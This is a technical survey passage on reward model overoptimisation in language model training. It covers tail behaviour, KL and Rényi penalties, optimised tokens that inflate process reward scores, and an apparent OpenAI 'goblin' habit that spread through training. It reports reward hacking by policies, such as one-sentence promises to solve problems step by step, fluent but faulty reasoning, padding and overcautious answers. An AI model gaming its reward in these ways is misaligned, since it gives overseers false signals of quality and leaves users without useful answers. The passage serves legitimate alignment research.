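Light tails aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the error and the true quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. They believe that real reward models violate the independence assumption, and a counterexample in their paper shows how much this can matter. Let $V$ be standard normal. Let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a response with a reward of 20 almost certainly owes it to a large error, and large errors occur only when $V$ is at most 1. Selecting for ever higher rewards therefore leaves average quality near 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours responses with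 $V$ close to 1 among those with errors.)

Something similar happens with ordinary answers to maths and coding problems. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models, including the two Skywork models above. Correct answers nearly always scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers usually varied more. If scores are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for correct and wrong answers gives the sample size $n^\star$ at which wrong answers catch up:

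$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

The Qwen-based Skywork model gives Llama 3 8B's correct answers to GSM8K problems an average score of 6.4, with a variance of 2.2, and its wrong answers an average of 2.5, with a variance of 7.5. These figures put $n^\star$ at only about 120, but for most problems the predicted failure came later or not at all. Across the full collection, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer rose from 33% with 32 samples to 39% with 8,192. The model's scores on the GSM8K answers have a longer tail on the low side, so a normal curve probably overestimates how often wrong answers reach the top.

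Random nonsense is much less likely to score highly than these wrong answers. Its scores are lower on average and vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.64 on the Llama-based model, compared with about 5 for wrong GSM8K answers. The prompts differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that plausible mistakes are a far bigger concern than gibberish for a developer who picks the highest-scoring of many samples.

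### What an improbable string costs

Kwa and colleagues also used optimisation to find high-scoring strings for Starling, and worked out what it would cost a policy to use the best one. Llama 2 7B Chat gives this string of 133 tokens a log-probability of −1339.70, or about −10 per token. That is about what a model would assign if it considered all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely at every step. Suppose a policy writes the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama 2. The KL divergence is about

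$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.70) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

The string scores 2.2377, and the average reward rises by

$$0.01 \times (2.2377 + 0.3329) \approx 0.026$$

The paper prints both formulas with a wrong sign. As printed, the first would make the KL divergence negative, which is impossible. The second subtracts 0.3329, which would give 0.019 instead of the stated gain of 0.02571. The stated gain implies that Llama 2's average reward is −0.3329.

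The string's gain of 0.026 is very small for 13.35 nats. With the same number of nats, a policy could keep only the best 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary responses, since $e^{13.35}$ is about 630,000. If rewards are normally distributed, that would raise the average reward by about 4.8 standard deviations. The string would give the larger gain only if the standard deviation of ordinary rewards were below 0.006.

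The optimal policy from the first section leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies a response's odds by $e^{\beta r}$, so a string that scores 2.57 points above the average response needs a $\beta$ of about 520 to offset its low log-probability. At that $\beta$, a one-point difference between two ordinary answers changes their relative odds by a factor of $e^{520}$. The policy would already be concentrated on its highest-scoring ordinary answers, so the string would have to outscore those instead of the average response.

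Picking the best of $n$ samples doesn't make Kwa and colleagues' string easier to reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known upper bound on this method's KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. By that bound, 13.35 nats is enough to pick the best of about 1.7 million samples. A developer would need about $10^{582}$ samples to have a reasonable chance of getting the string once.

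Wahi's own example shows that where an error lies can matter more than how large it is. The example has five possible outputs, each with a true quality between 0 and 1, and in both versions the scorer overrates one of them by 0.9. In the first version, it gives 1.0 to an output with a quality of 0.1 that the starting model writes 0.5% of the time. Picking the best of more and more samples raises average quality from 0.31 to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.1. In the second version, the scorer gives 0.9 to an output with a quality of 0 that the model writes half the time, and average quality falls from the start.

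A high score for nonsense therefore proves that the reward model is wrong about that string, but not that ordinary training would reach it. The searches behind sets A and B had no KL penalty, and the researchers don't report how likely the strings would be under an ordinary chat model. At 10 nats per token, a string of 2,048 tokens would have a log-probability of around −20,600, and set B's lead over GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model would offset this only at a $\beta$ of about 780.

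That estimate may be much too high, because the optimised strings are repetitive. Once a language model has written the same fragment several times, it usually gives another repetition a high probability, so this kind of nonsense can add far less than 10 nats per token to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can learn to write such nonsense when the reward for it is extreme enough. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text with a few too many instances of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing else, and its reward passed a billion. Because the researchers built the error into the reward, the experiment shows the effect a heavy tail can have but isn't evidence that real reward models have one.

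### Penalties that react to rare extremes

The 1% example also exposes a weakness of the KL divergence. It averages the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model over the policy's responses, so using a string rarely dilutes its cost. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha > 1$ is

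$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

The largest probability ratio dominates this divergence. If a policy produces Kwa and colleagues' string 1% of the time, its divergence at order 2 is about $2\ln 0.01 + 1339.70$, or 1,330 nats, while its KL divergence is 13.35 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where limiting the KL divergence does not.

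Another paper agrees with Kwa and colleagues that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when nonsense was optimised against the Llama-based Skywork model with a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The Skywork scores kept rising, while a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the tail was lighter, and the two models' scores rose together before levelling off.

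This is consistent with the earlier finding of light tails, because Kwa and colleagues' theorems concern scores under the starting model, and optimisation can create a heavy tail. It also doesn't show that a KL-penalised chatbot would drift into gibberish. In this set-up, the text that reached the reward model was already nonsense before the policy had changed, so the policy was never penalised for leaving ordinary language.

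The evidence that Rényi penalties helped is also weak. The second reward model was an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, and Fein and colleagues found that such a model couldn't distinguish correct maths solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so a rising score from it on scrambled text is little evidence of better answers.

### When a search fails

A reward model may look safe only because an optimiser failed to find tokens that raise its reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) added up to 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions and scored them with three process reward models. They optimised the tokens on eight competition problems and tested them on eight others. The table gives average rewards, from 0 to 1, with no added tokens and with 100.

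| Process reward model | Optimised problems, before / after | Other problems, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 / 0.954 | 0.305 / 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 / 0.346 | 0.320 / 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.658 / 0.437 | 0.287 / 0.245 |

It is easy to find tokens that inflate the smallest model's reward, and the same tokens work on problems outside the search. The Qwen model appears completely resistant. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because its reward is the lowest score of any step, so tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's.

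An optimiser that finishes with a lower reward than it started with has not found the best tokens available, and may not have come close. Even with a single added token, the best reward it found for the Qwen model was 0.355, well below the original 0.658. An exhaustive search would find the true maximum for one token without an optimiser, but it is impossible for 100 tokens. A failed search at that length could therefore mean either that the reward model is robust or that the search was weak.

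Tiwari and colleagues then trained policies in the ordinary way against two of these models. With Skywork 1.5B, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never passed about 4%, and the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy wrote only one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model had withstood the optimised tokens but failed faster than Skywork here, and neither policy learned to write gibberish.

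## What policies exploit during training

An optimiser that edits text token by token can find nonsense with an enormous score, whereas a policy in training learns only from the responses it samples. Training raises the probability of responses that scored above average, so an error in the reward model affects the policy only if the policy already sometimes writes the overrated response, or can reach it through small changes that each increase the reward.

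Consider a very simple policy that has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response $y$, with a softmax to turn these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, training pushes $\theta_y$ up or down in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A nonsense string with a probability of one in a trillion and a 10-point lead over the average gets a push of $10^{-11}$. A response with a probability of 1% and a lead of half a point gets 0.005, a push 500 million times as strong. In practice the nonsense string gets no push at all, because the policy will almost certainly never sample it.

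*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for this kind of policy. If a reward model scores one good response far enough above all others, the training time needed for a given improvement is at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's starting probability. The same reasoning applies to a bad response with an inflated score.

Training can reach an exploit that is rare at first if smaller steps towards it also raise the score. Suppose an exploit combines six unusual features, each of which appears independently in one response out of ten, so that all six appear together in one out of a million. If each feature raises the score on its own, training makes each one more common, and responses with all six soon follow. If only the full set scores well, the policy has to sample that one response in a million before training can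 reinforce it. The optimised nonsense in set A offers no gradual path along its length, because its first seven eighths scored below GPT-5's answers.

Knowing a reward model's flaws is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will do. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published ways of fooling judges a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge. The aim is to let developers screen judges before training.

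### Overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

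Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while the proxy scores kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The formulas that fit the gold scores are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. Larger proxies have smaller values of $\beta$, so their curves turn down later.

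The table reads one best-of-$n$ curve with invented coefficients, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Ten samples give 72% of the largest possible gain, 1,400 give all of it, and 60,000 give slightly less. The gold score peaks at $a^2/4b$, when $d = a/2b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence on any best-of-$n$ curve, and at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence on a reinforcement learning curve.

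Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite there.

Individual answers are much less orderly than the averages suggest. The paper lists what a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

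| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

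The correct answer is a sponge, but the proxy scores longer, wrong sentences higher. The gold model also wrongly scores the pothole answer above the sponge. The gold model's curves therefore measure the gap between two reward models, and the gap between a reward model and people could be wider. The proxy's picks also don't drift towards gibberish. The least coherent text in the table is the one sample the proxy didn't choose, and its pick from 30,000 samples is a fluent sentence about road damage.

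Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score falls behind the proxy score. Some of the proxy's error is noise on ordinary answers. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, every extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. This fraction is below 1 but never negative, so such noise slows the gain without reversing it. The researchers attribute most of the actual decline to responses that are unlike the proxy's training data, where the relation between the two scores weakens.

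### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the formula had half the prediction error of a quadratic curve. Smaller policies, and policies with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

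The decline can be steep with recent language models too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and used an OpenAssistant reward model to pick one. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Picking the best of 512 samples moves the output distribution only about 5.2 nats of KL divergence from the original model's. Yano and colleagues used a stronger reward model and still found improvement at 8,192 samples, so the point at which accuracy peaks depends mostly on the reward model.

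Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in quality is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

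where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The part with $K$ reproduces the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. The other part is a ceiling set by the data. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation adds nothing that the comparisons can support.

The ceiling rises very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies $M$ by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$. However, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The experiments are therefore clear evidence of diminishing returns but much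 weaker evidence for any particular formula. They also didn't train a policy, and only chose among or reweighted 8,192 samples per prompt.

The proof assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so a response that appears in no comparison has average expected quality, and an ideal scorer would score it as average. This assumption matters for degenerate responses because real reward models may give unseen strings very high scores.

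### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an exploit that consisted of ordinary words. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase did not look alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that "goblin" was concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality, a ChatGPT option that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

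One training reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward scored the outputs with either word higher on average. OpenAI does not report the size of the difference or the number of datasets. The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, since answers that mention these creatures may be more playful in other ways.

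The advantage need not have been large. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies a rare word's initial frequency by about $e^{\beta\delta}$, where $\delta$ is how much higher responses containing the word score on average. A 175% rise is a factor of 2.75, which requires $\beta\delta$ to be about 1. With $\beta = 1$, that is a one-point lead, the gap at which a reward model implies a 73% preference.

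The habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Developers applied the reward only to prompts for that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The habit spread further because developers used model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. Some high-scoring examples mentioned creatures, and the next model learned the habit from them. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so its coding assistant needed an explicit instruction not to mention goblins.

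A one-word test on this reward could at best have given a warning. A researcher could have combined the Nerdy instructions with a question that has a one-word answer, scored every token, and perhaps found "goblin" and other creature words near the top. That would have been useful, because the investigators found the other creature words only after the habit had spread. But the list of high-scoring playful words would probably have been long, and it would not have shown which ones the policy was about to overuse, because that depends on how often the policy already writes each word in full answers.

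The test could also have missed the problem. "Goblin" is a poor answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, so it might score badly there even if "a little goblin in your code" raises the score of a programming answer. No test of the reward alone could have shown that the habit would spread to prompts without the reward or return through the fine-tuning data.

Swapping words in complete answers would be more informative. If "a little goblin" consistently outscores "a little glitch" in otherwise identical text, the word caused the difference. This test requires candidate words, which researchers could find early by counting which words become more frequent during training.

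### Where policies drift

The most familiar drift is toward verbosity, because many reward models favor longer responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one policy raised its scores by writing longer responses when trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but its response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Policies can also drift toward excess caution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small language models to avoid unsupported claims. Their strictest reward was 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. Another reward measured only how many key points from a checklist the answer covered. A third combined these two and added a small bonus for relevance. The table shows the share of answers that were fully supported, the coverage of key points, and the average number of factual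 sentences.

| Reward | Qwen3 4B: supported / coverage / sentences | DeepSeek-R1 8B: supported / coverage / sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 / 0.459 / 16.0 | 0.206 / 0.364 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 / 0.334 / 11.7 | 0.512 / 0.163 / 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 / 0.546 / 36.0 | 0.149 / 0.528 / 34.5 |
| Combined | 0.273 / 0.499 / 24.9 | 0.382 / 0.461 / 17.8 |

(The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 8B that learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.)

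With the support-only reward, both models learned to write shorter answers, and a rough calculation shows how much this alone could raise the share of supported answers. If each sentence independently has the same chance $q$ of being supported, an answer with $m$ sentences earns the reward with probability $q^m$. Qwen's figures before training imply a $q$ of about 0.91. At that $q$, shortening its answers to 11.7 sentences would raise the share to 0.32, which accounts for a little over half of the actual gain. For the DeepSeek model, shortening answers to 8.6 sentences would raise the share to 0.50, which accounts for nearly the whole gain, so its individual sentences may hardly have become more reliable.

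Unlike in the sponge and tornado cases, the reward could be entirely accurate about support and still teach excess caution, because it does not account for what a useful answer should include. The caution also spread, as the goblins did. Qwen's win rate in creative writing against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, although creative writing has little need for supported claims.

A related habit is apologising. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list overcautious answers, redundancy and stylistic imitation without substance among the usual results of overoptimisation.

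In maths, that imitation looks like careful reasoning, as in the elaborate but faulty solutions from Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with a small Skywork model. These solutions had steps, notation and a conclusion. Such surface features make up much of what the reward model had learned to associate with correct work.

Checklist rewards can push policies towards very short outputs. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write scientific abstracts that match eight specified attributes, such as the research area, the organism studied and the type of experiment. The reward was the share of attributes that another language model could correctly identify in the text. Real abstracts in the dataset average around 300 tokens, but during training the policy began to write single sentences. One, about synaptic plasticity and spatial memory in fruit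 flies, scored eight out of eight. By a standard measure, the outputs also became much less like real abstracts.

A response can earn some of those points just by being short. One attribute in the example was that the abstract mentions no specific disease, which a single sentence about fruit flies satisfies. The checklist in Wang and colleagues' experiment made answers longer, because it rewarded key points and each one takes words to state. Whether a checklist makes answers bloated or terse thus depends on how much text its items require.

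The one-sentence abstract falls between realistic and degenerate responses. It is grammatical, relevant, and a reasonable answer to a request for a summary, but no one would take it for an abstract. Hu and colleagues prevented the problem by mixing reinforcement learning with ordinary training on full-length abstracts, which they had selected from the model's earlier outputs for matching the attributes well.

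### Conditions for realistic and degenerate exploits

None of these studies varies the KL penalty, reward type, training length and preference data together, so comparing the effects of these factors requires comparing results from different experiments.

The KL penalty works mainly against degenerate text. Suppose a policy goes from using "goblin" in 1% of its responses to using it in 3%, and otherwise changes nothing. The KL divergence is

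$$0.03\,\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97\,\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}$$

If a policy wrote Kwa and colleagues' optimised string in 1% of its responses, the penalty would be a thousand times as large. A penalty strong enough to prevent the goblins would prevent nearly all learning.

The penalty may do less than developers hope, even against larger changes. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty only stopped the policy sooner, as ending the run early would have. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Miao and colleagues accept that penalties on token probabilities reduce exploitation, but argue that they also prevent improvements that require different wording.

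The type of reward helps determine whether the easiest exploit is degenerate. Scalar reward models mostly give very short answers low scores, so policies trained against them tend to move towards text that looks like a good answer. The collapses into contentless answers happened with judges and process reward models. Those exploits were also easy to reach. Language models often write "Let's solve this problem step by step", so the sentence had a high starting probability as well as a high reward, a combination that random tokens never have.

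A better judge delays exploitation but doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason before giving a verdict with small judges that don't, using a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judge. But gold-standard scores fell to a very low level for the policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Scores for those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and then fell less. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed these declines and ranked the runs wrongly.

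Longer training gives a policy more opportunities to take small steps. The clearest example is the process reward runs, where policies improved before they started writing "Thank you." A policy can therefore learn a realistic exploit before a degenerate one, and which one a researcher reports may depend on how long the run lasts.

Preference data limits exploits in proportion to what it covers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the same data gave no improvement, while four times as much data did. Collecting new comparisons during training should help further. If a developer splits a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

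$$b\,d\,\log k$$

This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances of the stages can be summed. New comparisons of the policy's own outputs include the exploits it has already found, so annotators can reject those exploits. The comparisons contain no information about strings the policy has never written, but this doesn't matter as long as it never writes them.

### Accuracy on realistic pairs as a predictor

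Reward model benchmarks use full answers of the kind that policies write, but the evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on these answers predicts how well the trained policies perform. This makes scores on degenerate responses harder to dismiss.

Two studies from 2024 differ in emphasis on how well reward model evaluations predict the quality of trained policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* built a benchmark whose results correlated at 0.77 with people's preferences among the trained policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and showed that equally accurate reward models can produce different policies. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence to the contrary, that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation about equally well.

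In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects answers and trains policies. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven test sets, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. For the training test, the team used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, and these had either started from a language model related to the policy's but not the same, or learned from prompts unlike those in the policy's training.

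Results vary widely across later benchmarks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared a general multilingual benchmark, M-RewardBench, with its own benchmark of cultural knowledge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (2026) studies judges that write a rationale before their verdict. The table gives correlations with results after policy training, except where noted.

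| Study | Measure of accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | Its own benchmark | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2, for best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | M-RewardBench | Below 0.32 in size |
| The same study | Its own cultural benchmark | Above 0.77 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own benchmark, for best of $n$ | 0.26 (rank correlation) |
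| The same study | Its own benchmark, for PPO | 0.37 (rank correlation) |
| *R-Align* | Share of correct verdicts on three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The cultural benchmark did well partly because it resembles the tasks used to test the policies. A narrow range of scores can also hide a real relation. On one benchmark in *R-Align*, every judge got between 73% and 76% of verdicts right, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. When *R-Align* also checked whether a judge's rationale was sound, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95. A judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and a policy trained with that judge may learn to satisfy the bad reason.

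Razin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for part of the gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy training also depends on how far apart they are. They measure this with the reward variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Picking the best of $n$ samples has no such problem because only the order matters, and there a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. That fits the contrast in Malik and colleagues' results.

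In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against reward models with different mixtures of training data, plus an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the scores. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These figures come from only about half a dozen reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that the artificial one lowers the accuracy correlations, so the results don't show that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, policies that used imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and their gold reward could fall.

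Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Degenerate responses add very little to the variance because policies rarely produce them. A string that has a probability of one in a trillion and scores 10 points above other responses adds about $10^{-10}$. If 1% of responses contain the word "goblin" and score one point above the rest, they add about 0.01, which is a hundred million times as much.

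Some errors on realistic pairs are also harmless or even helpful. Underrating a mediocre answer, for instance, may speed up the policy's move to better ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights each wrong ranking by how much it would harm policy training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicts policy performance better than ordinary accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more.

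## Detecting responses a reward model cannot judge

Researchers usually uncover a reward model's errors by comparing its scores with something more reliable, such as correct answers, human labels or a larger reward model. A developer scoring a new response often has nothing of the kind. Several methods therefore use reward models themselves to estimate how far to trust a score, and many of them lower the score accordingly:

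$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $u$.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues measured the damage from best-of-512 selection in order to test a remedy they call caution. They take the hidden state $T(x,y)$ from the tenth layer of a frozen reward model and train a second, lightweight network $P$ to predict it. The uncertainty is the squared prediction error:

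$$u(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

$P$ trains only on Llama 3.2 3B's answers to GSM8K training questions, without labels for which are correct. It learns to predict the hidden states of typical answers and does worse on unusual ones, so a large error suggests an answer is unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier used this kind of error for the opposite purpose, as a bonus for exploring new situations.

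The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples, then at 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder maths problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues say accuracy rises with every increase in samples, but in their table it ends 1.5 points below its peak. Their headline gain of 15.5% compares the method's peak with the baseline's result at 512 samples. With 512 samples for both, the relative gain is about 13%.

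On the two harder datasets, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most familiar answer. Even on GSM8K, the reward contributed little. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on the same scale and varied $\lambda$ from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). The best value on GSM8K was 0.8, which presumably gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward.

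The penalty partly detects formatting. The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number after four hash signs, and most of Llama's answers follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution without the hash signs first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. If the grading software needs the hash signs to find the answer, some of the gain in accuracy comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

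The choice of $T$ matters a lot. When $P$ learned to predict the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy never exceeded that of the reward alone. A more powerful $P$ did slightly worse because it could also predict unusual answers.

All of these tests used complete answers sampled from a chat model. Yu and colleagues didn't test single words, blanks or nonsense.

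### Outliers in a compressed representation

A reward model's hidden states contain much that has nothing to do with preferences, which makes it hard to tell which differences matter. Miao and colleagues therefore train a reward model with an information bottleneck. An encoder converts each response into a normal distribution over a compressed vector $s$, and a small network $g$ converts a sample of $s$ into the score. The loss on a pair is

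$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \gamma \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second penalizes the information about the response that the encoder keeps in $s$, so the encoder should learn to keep mainly what helps predict the annotators' choices.

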